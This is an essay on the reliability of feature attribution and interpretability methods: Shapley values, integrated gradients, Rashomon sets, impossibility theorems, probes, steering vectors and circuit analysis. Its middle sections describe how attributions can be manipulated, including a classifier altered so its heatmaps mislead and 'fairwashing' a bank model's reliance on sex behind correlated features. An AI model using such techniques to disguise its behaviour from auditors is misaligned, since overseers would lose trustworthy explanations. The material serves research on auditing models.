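Two methods with the same baseline can still disagree, as they did for the minimum of two features. For f = (x₁ + x₂)³, a baseline of (0, 0) and the input (5, 1), integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, while Shapley values that switch features from baseline to input give 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the integrated gradients result somewhat more principled because its attributions are in the same 5 to 1 ratio as the features. The methods also evaluate the model on different inputs. For a photograph with a black baseline, integrated gradients uses darker versions of the picture, while the Shapley calculation uses versions with some pixels blacked out.

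### How often methods disagree

In practice, such differences are large. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median rank correlations were below 0.5 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues found LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients frequently contradicted one another on four real datasets. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), practitioners could not reliably resolve such conflicts.

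These results show that users can't treat the methods as interchangeable, but not that any method is wrong. A gradient and a Shapley value measure different things, and Sarpong and Commey remark that it would be strange if they agreed. *GRANITE* (2026) builds this distinction into its definition of the disagreement problem, under which two explanations of the same kind disagree only if they differ in how they fill in missing features or treat interactions between features. It also shows that correlated features are enough to cause disagreement, even for a feature that enters the model linearly, as x₁ does in f = x₁.

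Before anyone reports a real disagreement, Sarpong and Commey want three checks:

1. Both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Their value functions and baselines match.
3. Neither result is far from a more expensive, more accurate calculation.

The cube example would pass all three checks, although the two methods disagree only because they take different paths from baseline to input. Sarpong and Commey include this path among the choices that must match, so it belongs on the checklist. Once the path also matches, two exact calculations give the same result, so any remaining gap must come from approximation or a programming error.

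### A property of the model and the stated choices together

A defender of attribution methods can reply that these choices do not make the numbers arbitrary, because the attribution is a definite quantity once the function, input, data, baseline and rule for missing features are fixed. Two people who use the same specification must get the same answer, and if one makes a mistake, the other can show it.

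This reply is correct, and speed is a fair comparison because it is a real quantity even though it depends on a frame of reference. But this makes the attribution a property of the whole combination, so "the importance of x₂ to the model" is an incomplete description until the rest of the combination is stated.

A complete specification also doesn't guarantee that the number means what a reader expects. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be nonzero for features that are irrelevant to a prediction and zero for relevant ones. As an example of the first case, suppose a model returns 1 if at least one of two independent fair bits is 1, and the input is (1, 0). The first bit guarantees the output, so the second makes no difference to this prediction. Its Shapley value is nevertheless −⅛, because a 0 in the second bit makes an output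 of 1 less likely when the first bit is unknown. Marginal and conditional expectations agree here, so choosing between them would not change the result. The value is correct, but it doesn't measure whether the second bit mattered in this case.

The reply therefore places a duty on whoever publishes an attribution. For a Shapley value, the reader needs to know:

- which output it explains, such as a probability or its log-odds, and for which input
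- which features were on the list, including any that the model does not read
- how the calculation filled in missing features, and from which population
- how the analyst estimated any conditional distribution, or which causal graph the method assumed
- how large the approximation error is

For integrated gradients, the reader needs to know the baseline and the path instead of the middle items. For permutation importance, the reader needs to know the loss, the dataset and any restriction on the shuffling.

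"SHAP gives x₂ an importance of 0.45" leaves out nearly all of the choices behind the number. A full statement would say that 0.45 is the exact Shapley value of x₂ for the output of f at (1, 1), with x₁ and x₂ as the listed features. It would also say that the value was calculated with conditional expectations for a normal distribution with means of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A reader could then check the claim and see that the 0.45 might come from the correlation rather than from anything the model does with x₂.

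## Why the same behaviour can come with different attributions, and the reverse

A complete specification makes an attribution reproducible, but readers usually want to use the attribution to infer how the model behaves. Two models that make the same predictions can get different attributions, and two models can get the same attribution even though one model's output rises with the feature and the other's falls.

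### Scores and probabilities

A classifier with several classes usually computes a score fᵢ(x) for each class i, also known as a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Many attribution methods explain the score, not the probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* why this is risky. If one adds the same function g(x) to every score, the factor exp(g(x)) cancels from the fraction and all the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of every score changes:

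∇(fᵢ + g) = ∇fᵢ + ∇g

Suppose a model with two classes has the scores f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = 0. Adding g = 10x₂ to both gives x₁ + 10x₂ and 10x₂. The probability of the first class is 1/(1 + exp(−x₁)) in both cases, so x₂ has no effect on any prediction. Yet the gradient of the first score changes from (1, 0) to (1, 10). At the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values for that score also change from (1, 0) to (1, 10).

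Gradients of log-probabilities avoid the problem, because

∇log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ.

The shift adds ∇g to the first term, and the second term subtracts it again because the probabilities sum to 1. But these gradients shrink as the model becomes confident. In the example, the slope of log p₁ with respect to x₁ is 1 − p₁, which is only 0.001 when p₁ is 99.9%. The difference f₁ − f₂, which equals the log-odds of the two classes, is often more convenient because the shift doesn't affect it and its slope stays at 1. A logistic regression with two classes computes only this difference, so it has no separate logits for a shift to change.

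Someone could use the shift to mislead. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered version of VGG19, an image classifier. Heatmaps based on its scores highlighted the upper left corner whatever the picture showed, while heatmaps based on its probabilities did not change from the original model's.

Honest developers also have to choose which output to explain. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) criticizes attribution methods for often not distinguishing clearly between scores and probabilities. In its tests, methods that integrate gradients did better with scores, and class activation maps, which use a late layer of the network, did better with probabilities.

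Score gradients in ordinary networks usually look sensible, which is puzzling if the probabilities don't determine g. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that each score implicitly estimates how common an input is within its class. In their experiments on small photographs, gradients became more structured and informative when training improved this estimate, and less so when training made it worse. A score gradient may therefore partly describe what pictures of a class look like, rather than how the network tells the classes apart. The same problem affects deletion tests that track the score, so they recommend tracking probabilities or accuracy instead.

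### Freedom away from the data

The softmax shift preserves the probabilities for every possible input. Two models that have to agree only on real cases can differ much more. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in real cases, like the readings of two perfect thermometers in the same room. The functions x₁, x₂ and 10x₁ − 9x₂ then make identical predictions, but their weights are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9). The data determine only the sum of the weights, because the two readings always change together.

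Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) generalise this in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. If the data vary in d directions out of D, the model's outputs on the data fix its slope in those d directions and leave the other D − d free. So for any classifier and any target explanation, a second classifier exists that gives the same output on all the data and whose gradient is close to the target. The mean squared difference between gradient and target is at most d/D, once both are scaled so that no component exceeds 0.5 in size. With 1,000 pixels and 20 directions, this bound is 0.02.

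In their example, a bank's model gives a weight of 0.9 to an applicant's sex, coded as 1 or −1, and 0.1 to income. The bank adds a feature for taxes paid, which are always 40% of income. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, adding 1,000 times this quantity to the model's output changes no decision. The weights become 0.9 for sex, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. In a chart of weight times value, sex is now barely visible next to income and taxes.

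An auditor can undo this disguise by adding up the contributions of features that always move together. For an applicant with a (rescaled) income of 1, income contributes 400.1 and taxes contribute −400, which sum to 0.1, as in the original model. Sex still has a weight of 0.9, because it is not a function of income and taxes, and the data therefore fix its weight. To change that weight, the bank would need other features that determine sex.

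Anders and colleagues trained copies of neural networks for images to keep the original networks' outputs but produce attribution maps that showed the number 42. This worked for gradients, integrated gradients and relevance propagation, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

They propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the directions in which the data vary. All three thermometer functions then get (½, ½). These projected attributions were considerably harder to manipulate, even in networks trained for that purpose. But finding the directions can take a lot of computation. For one set of small photographs, it took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projection also gives x₂ half the credit in a model that never uses it, much as conditional Shapley values do.

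Projection doesn't solve the suppressor problem either. When the noise is exactly shared, so that x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, the real cases lie on two parallel lines, one per class. The perfect model x₁ − x₂ is constant along each line, so projecting its gradient onto the line gives zero for the informative feature x₁ as well as for the suppressor x₂.

This freedom also doesn't explain why suppressors get weight in the first place. In the Gaussian example, the data cover the whole plane, so they determine the optimal model everywhere, yet the suppressor still has a weight of −0.71.

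A defender of attributions can reply that someone with full access to the model knows what it computes on every input, including inputs unlike the data, so the weights of 10 and −9 correctly describe a model that will fail badly if a thermometer breaks. If x₂ drops to 0 while x₁ stays at 1, the three functions return 1, 0 and 10. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) reports a similar result for policies, which are rules for choosing a series of actions. Formal verification showed that several policies behaved identically under the original conditions, but their attributions differed, and so did their behaviour when conditions changed. Different attributions can therefore reveal a real difference that ordinary test data would miss.

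### Equally accurate models

In practice a developer usually has one trained model out of many that would have predicted about as well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Fisher and colleagues define a Rashomon set as all the models in a chosen class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model:

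R(ε) = { f in the class : expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of the reference + ε }

They call the range of reliance within this set model class reliance. The thermometers again make a simple example. Let the readings have a variance of 1, let the target be the reading plus independent noise with a variance of 0.5, and consider the models

f(x₁, x₂) = wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂.

These models all have a mean squared error of 0.5. Shuffling x₁ raises the error to 0.5 + 2w², so the reliance on x₁ is 1 + 4w². If w can be anything from 0 to 1, the reliance ranges from 1 to 5. If the class also includes w = 10, the upper end is at least 401. The range therefore depends on which models the analyst includes, but in both cases the lower end of 1 shows that a good model need not use x₁.

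Shuffling both readings together gives a reliance of 5 for every w. The data determine how much these models rely on the pair, but not how that reliance divides between the two readings.

Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. They couldn't inspect the formula, so they studied a flexible class of models that predicted the scores well. From the range of how much these models relied on race, sex and possible proxies for them, they concluded that these features were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS. This inference requires the class to contain at least one good model that relies on those features as much as COMPAS does, and we can't establish that from the scores alone.

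According to *VAR* (2025), researchers can now list every model in the Rashomon set for decision trees and generalised additive models, but can only sample part of the set for neural networks.

Even a new random seed can change a ranking of features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in a preprint called *The Attribution Impossibility*, report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also prove that if two good models order a pair of features differently, no ranking can be stable, faithful to each model and free of ties, because a single ranking cannot agree with two opposite ones. They recommend averaging SHAP importances over at least 25 models and reporting ties where the models don't support an order. The average is more stable, but it describes a collection of models, and a rejected applicant needs an explanation of the model used in her case.

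Equally accurate models can also make their mistakes on different people, so that one model denies a loan that another would approve, as *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out. Different attributions may then reflect different decisions. The size of a set of equally accurate models is a poor guide to how often its models disagree. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), two sources of randomness in training, shuffling and dropout (randomly switching off units), produced the largest sets on tabular data, but the models in those sets were more consistent in their individual predictions.

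### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

With one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, integrated gradients gives f(1) − f(0). Two functions that both get an attribution of 1 are

f(t) = t

f(t) = 4t − 3t²

At the input, the first model has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of −2. Someone who wants a higher output would therefore raise t slightly in the first model and lower it slightly in the second. Every function of the form t + ct(1 − t) gets an attribution of 1, but its slope at the input is 1 − c, so the same attribution is compatible with any slope.

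Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turn this into a general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem makes two assumptions about the attribution method and one about the models:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between f(x) and the model's average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if f is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
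- **A rich model class:** for either of the behaviours one wants to tell apart, the class contains every model that behaves that way near the input and is piecewise linear, with two pieces, elsewhere.

The baseline must also include some values outside the neighbourhood of the input. Integrated gradients (for sufficiently smooth models) and marginal Shapley values are complete and linear. ReLU networks of reasonable size are a rich enough class. Conditional Shapley values are not linear in this sense, since they gave x₂ a credit of 0.45 for f = x₁. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values but do not prove one.

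Now suppose a user has to decide from the attributions whether the output rises or falls with a feature near the input. Let specificity be the probability that her rule correctly recognises a rising model, and sensitivity the probability that it correctly recognises a falling one, each for the least favourable model of its kind. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves 1. A rule that recognises every falling model at least 90% of the time must therefore misjudge some rising models at least 90% of the time. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours, such as changing with the feature and not changing.

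The proof uses models that add up separate functions of the features. For these, completeness and linearity together leave only one possible attribution:

attribution of feature j = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline

This formula doesn't contain the slope near xⱼ. One can therefore fix any behaviour near the input and bend the function elsewhere until the attribution has any desired value. With an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, two such functions are:

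| Value of t | Rising near the input | Falling near the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Straight lines connect the values. Both functions return 1 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete and linear method gives both an attribution of zero. A rule that uses only the attribution must therefore have the same probability h of answering "falling" for each function. It is right about the second function with probability h and about the first with probability 1 − h, and these probabilities add up to 1.

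The theorem is about methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues misread it when they describe it as proof that the two properties cannot coexist.

Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect. The theorem does not cover this case, because it applies only to features with more than a few possible values, and a criterion is either in force or not. But exclusive-or shows that the inference is unsafe for such features too. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), switching on one feature raises the output from 0 to 1, and then switching on the other lowers it back to 0. Each feature contributes +1 when switched on first and −1 when switched on second, so its Shapley value is zero, although switching off either one at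 the input would change the output by 1.

### How far the theorem reaches

The reply about full access is weaker here than it was for the thermometers, because a developer who has the function can evaluate it near the input and see whether it rises. The information she needs is in the model but not in the attributions. The theorem concerns a user who has only the attributions, or who relies on them to avoid examining the function.

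One could also reply that the functions in the proof are artificial and may be rare among trained networks. The theorem concerns a rule's worst case, so it cannot show how often the rule fails. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also average over simple models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1 the attribution and the slope have different signs in 25% to 50% of the models.

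Their calculation assumes that the baseline averages zero, but the stated result omits this condition. For n = 2, the signs differ in 31% of the models when the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. They differ in only 2% when the baseline is always 0.8, which meets the stated conditions. Disagreement on average is therefore possible in very simple models, but how often it occurs depends heavily on the baseline.

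They also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, ten per dataset. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied individual features by up to 10% of their range in either direction. One task was to predict from the attribution whether increasing the feature would give a higher output than decreasing it. The other was to identify features to which the output was unusually sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

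The first task was harder for SHAP than necessary because the researchers predicted a rise whenever the attribution exceeded a threshold. This rule can fail even for a linear model, where the attribution is wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]). In the house-price example, a house of 80 m² gets an attribution of −40,000 for floor area because the average house has 100 m², yet extra floor area would raise its estimate. A careful user would account for which side of the average the house is on. The theorem covers users who make this correction, but the experiment does not.

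Integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. This fits the same explanation, because above the minimum the attribution has the same sign as the average slope. The experiment is good evidence against a common way of interpreting attributions, found in work that Bilodeau and colleagues cite. It is weaker evidence that trained networks often resemble the functions in the proof.

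The theorem does not apply to some restricted classes of model. In a linear model, dividing the SHAP attribution by xⱼ − E[xⱼ] gives the weight, as long as the feature is not exactly average. If a model can only rise or only fall with a feature, you can tell which from the sign of a non-zero integrated gradients attribution and whether the baseline is above or below the feature's value. Limiting the function's steepness is not enough, since neither function in the table has a slope steeper than 1. However, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that attributions to groups of features avoid it.

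Some designers give up one or both axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* calls completeness overly restrictive and keeps only linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, is neither complete nor linear, because its scores have meaning only relative to one another. Adding a constant to all of them changes their sum but not what they mean. The theorem does not apply to such methods, but this alone does not make them reliable.

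The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient. A non-zero gradient gives the right direction for a sufficiently small change, but how small depends on the model. A function can be flat very close to the input and change steeply just beyond, so that it has the same gradient at the input as a constant function. Gradients therefore cannot detect sensitivity within one fixed radius for every model in a rich class, although Bilodeau and colleagues claim that they can for all differentiable models.

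The most dependable option is to query the model directly. Suppose the slope with respect to a feature never exceeds 1, and a developer wants to know whether the output changes by 0.01 or more as the feature rises by 0.05. Five evaluations spaced 0.01 apart are enough. If they all return the original output, the output cannot change by more than 0.005 between them.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for randomly chosen evaluations. The guarantee also requires a known limit on the slope, and the number of evaluations it needs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a comparable change with a probability above 90%.

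## Whether the problem recurs for components inside a network

Evaluating a model near an input shows how its output changes as the input changes, but not how the network computes that output. To find out, researchers study activations, the numbers that hidden units produce between input and output. They ask whether a unit, or a direction that combines many units, represents a concept such as sentiment. They also look for circuits, which are subnetworks that perform a task by themselves.

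### Why the best detector points the wrong way

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations to detect a concept. Its features are hidden units, so the earlier argument about suppressors applies to it directly. Suppose the activations h of one layer are normally distributed, with mean μ₁ for texts that contain the concept, mean μ₀ for other texts, and the same covariance matrix Σ in both groups. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

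−½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₁) + ½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀).

The terms quadratic in h cancel, which leaves hᵀΣ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) plus a constant. The weights of the best probe are therefore proportional to

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀.

The mean difference Δμ is the average change in the activations when the concept is present. It is also the probe's activation pattern, up to scale. The probe's weights are Δμ multiplied by the inverse covariance, so they usually point in a different direction from Δμ.

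Take two hidden units, A and B, and let the concept be "this text is a complaint". Unit A averages 3 for complaints and 1 for other texts, while unit B averages 2 for both. Each unit has a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Both are also more active for longer texts, so their correlation within each group is 0.8. The best probe has weights in the ratio 1 to −0.8, which puts its direction 39 degrees away from the mean difference, (2, 0). If half the texts are complaints, unit A alone classifies 84% of texts correctly and the probe classifies 95% correctly, so unit B is a suppressor: it improves the probe even though its average is the same for both groups.

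The angle matters for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the network's behaviour. The best direction depends on what the later layers compute. If they respond only to A, a step along the probe has 78% of the effect of an equally long step along the mean difference. If they compute A − 0.8B, it has 128% of the effect.

However, a push along the probe raises A and lowers B, a combination that is rare in real texts. We can account for this by measuring the size of a push u by its Mahalanobis distance, the square root of uᵀΣ⁻¹u. The most effective push of a given size is then proportional to Σw, the mean difference, even if the later layers compute exactly what the probe does. The mean difference is therefore arguably the better steering direction, but only under this particular measure of how far a push departs from normal activity.

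### Concept directions in image networks

Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018 to test whether an image network uses a concept. They train a linear classifier to separate activations of images with and without the concept, take its weights as the concept's direction, and check whether moving along this direction raises the network's output. In *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues replaced the weights with the activation pattern, which is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept.

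In one example, a model computes x₁ − x₂ and the concept changes both activations equally, so the concept has no effect on the output. The mean difference correctly gives a sensitivity of zero. The classifier's weights give a sensitivity that depends on the direction of unrelated variation in the data, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model uses the concept.

Pahde and colleagues also inserted known concepts into real data. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of 25,331 skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the images of one age group in a set of 12,611 X-rays of children's hands. A third dataset was of computer-generated birds. To find the true direction of a concept, they compared a network's activations for the same image with and without it. The mean difference was closer to this direction than the classifier's weights were in every convolutional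 layer of VGG16, but the weights separated the two groups of images better. The comparison favours the mean difference somewhat, because the average of the paired differences is also a difference of means.

The researchers also ran a more practical test of whether the direction helps to remove a shortcut. They briefly retrained each network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the chosen direction, then tested it on images that all had the timestamp or the extra brightness. The table gives the resulting accuracy, and its third column shows the best of four kinds of classifier for each case.

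| Network and shortcut | Before correction | Best classifier weights | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, timestamp | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| VGG16, brightness | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 54% | 60% | 73% |
| ResNet18, brightness | 48% | 74% | 67% |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55% | 55% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46% | 50% | 61% |

The mean difference did best in five of the six cases, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by eight points for ResNet18 with the timestamp and by five for EfficientNet-B0 with brightness. Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier weights for deciding whether a concept is present in an image, because that is what the classifier learned to do.

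### Detecting and steering in language models

Some researchers who work on language models don't make this distinction. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) says the mean difference captures the linear signal that best separates two conditions. According to the formula for the best probe, this is true only when the covariance has a special form. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) correctly notes that a trained probe can separate the conditions better than the mean difference does.

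Earlier studies had compared one trained probe with one mean difference, and some found that the mean difference steers better. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the two. A layer has several thousand units, and the covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than that has no inverse. They therefore added a constant λ to every variance:

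w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the direction fully accounts for the covariances, and as λ grows it approaches the mean difference.

They tested two concepts in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For truthfulness, the models read true and false answers to questions, and for sentiment, they read positive and negative reviews. To compare directions fairly, the researchers pushed the model's activations along each one until its next-word predictions on neutral sentences changed by the same amount.

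Detection worked best when λ was about the average variance of a unit, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with a direction closer to the mean difference for every model and concept. This was also true in 59 of 60 combinations when the researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths. For truthfulness, the direction at the average variance had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the mean difference.

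The results for sentiment are less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between them had 27% to 56% more effect. But the probe used the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When both used the same text, the extra effect disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. Matching the texts also produced an exception for truthfulness in Gemma, where the direction at the average variance steered 30% better than the mean difference, mostly because the mean difference had lost much of its effect. So detection and steering work best with different directions, but the mean difference is not always the best one for steering.

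### Whether anyone has measured suppression in large models

The large gain in detection suggests suppression but does not establish it. The inverse covariance subtracts noise that units share, but it also gives less weight to units that are noisy on their own. If all the units were uncorrelated, each unit's weight would be its mean difference divided by its variance, so the probe could point well away from the mean difference even with no suppressors.

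Measuring suppression would require finding units whose average activation does not depend on the concept, then showing that a probe retrained without them detects the concept less well. Comparing whole directions does not do this, so the claim that particular units in large language models act as suppressors is still an inference from the mathematics and from experiments like Sadeghi and Becker's.

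A further difficulty is that a suppressor can disappear when the same activations are described in different coordinates. In the complaints example, A and B can be replaced with (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. These coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, and both average 1.41 higher for complaints. Their weights in the best probe are 0.79 and 7.07, both positive. It is the same probe with the same accuracy, but neither new coordinate is a suppressor. A patient's age is a separate feature whatever the model does with it, but researchers disagree about whether single units are the natural parts of a network. The gap between the best probe and the mean difference remains after such a rotation.

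### Many circuits in one small network

Researchers can also try to identify the algorithm a network carries out and which units perform each step, rather than what one direction represents. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria lead to a single answer. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or, which was small enough to check every possible circuit.

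They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits still gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, by dividing its activations into a range that counts as 0 and a range that counts as 1. They found 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit. Such readings can describe different algorithms, which reach the same output through different intermediate steps. For example, exclusive-or can be computed as "at least one input is 1, and not both", or as "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse".

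Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for units that could carry out its steps. They tested candidates with interchange interventions, in which one runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms, but 159 ways of matching an algorithm to units in the network passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

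As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

These counts are high partly because the test is easy. Exclusive-or has only four input combinations, and a circuit passes if it gets the answers right, even if its numerical outputs differ from the full network's. Two circuits that differ by one spare connection also count separately. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that some disagreement is harmless, because a circuit can have both a coarse and a detailed description. But Méloux and colleagues kept the level of detail fixed, and their two strategies still allowed different algorithms.

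They also tried a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, and adding all the earlier layers to any of these gives a valid circuit for the whole network. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large language model, so it is unknown how many valid explanations one would have.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

An algorithm's steps need not correspond to separate units in a network. In an approach called causal abstraction, researchers therefore often re-express a layer's activations in new coordinates, usually by rotating them, and run interchange interventions on those coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if the new coordinates can be any reversible function of the old ones.

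They prove that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.

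The second and third assumptions explain why this is possible. The input can be recovered from the activations, so a complicated enough mapping can compute the algorithm's output and set the activations to values that make the network produce the same output. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the mapping performed.

The proof shows only that such a mapping exists, and finding it could require complete knowledge of the network. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained mappings and tested them on new examples. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and the task was to complete sentences like "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a book to", where the answer is Ann. Non-linear mappings matched even untrained models, whose weights were random, almost perfectly to an algorithm for the task. The theorem does not cover these untrained models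 because they cannot do the task.

Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after training. Restricting the test to linear mappings therefore makes it informative, but the result then depends on the assumption that the network stores information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that no one had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained language model, though it cites small networks that store information this way.

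Researchers studying probes had faced the same problem. A powerful probe can learn to compute a concept that the network does not represent, so around 2020 they proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise or how complicated it has to be. Sutter and colleagues point out that this debate never settled how powerful a probe should be.

### What an intervention establishes

Interventions provide evidence that probes cannot, as defenders of work on circuits can point out. If changing a unit changes the output, the unit affects the output, whatever the correlations in the data. But this does not show what the unit represents. Suppose the later layers compute A − 0.8B to recognise complaints, where B tracks only the length of the text. Raising B lowers the output, and fixing B at its average reduces accuracy from 95% to 84%. A researcher might conclude that B represents the absence of a complaint.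 She would have to compare B's activations across different texts to discover that it tracks length.

Sadeghi and Becker's experiment on unanswerable questions has a similar ambiguity. They asked three models 4,000 factual questions, collected one main answer and five randomly sampled answers to each, and labelled a question "unknown" if none of the six was correct. Steering towards the average activations for these questions made the models decline to answer more often. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, the share that turned into refusals was 44, 30 and 18 percentage points for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, compared with 7, 9 and 1 points for a random push with the same side effect, so the direction clearly matters. But in 68% to 92% of the "unknown" questions, the model's main answer was already a refusal before steering. The direction may therefore represent an intention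 to decline rather than a lack of knowledge, and we would expect more refusals in either case.

The comparison with random pushes also gives no reason to think that steering along the direction retrieves hidden knowledge, though the numbers of questions were small. Where a model's main answer was wrong but at least one of the five samples was correct, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the errors, and random pushes corrected 6%, 6% and 9%.

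An intervention can also miss a component that matters. If two parts of a network can each produce the same output, removing one may leave the output unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and argues that it makes explanations based on interventions non-identifiable. It takes the pragmatic view that an explanation is a simplified model that should answer a stated set of questions about the network. Explanations that are equally good for one purpose, such as predicting the effect of steering, can still disagree about the effects of untried interventions.

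The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis showed a dead fish "responding" to photographs of people, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. The paper shows a similar effect in an untrained BERT with random weights. A probe on its activations predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and reporting only effects that exceed those in the copy. For probes, this removes some false discoveries and makes the remaining effects much smaller.

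This control would not correct the mistake about unit B. A trained network may rely on B far more than a randomised copy does, and the effect would be real and repeatable. The paper puts such errors in a separate category, for cases where the measured quantity is not the one the claim is about.
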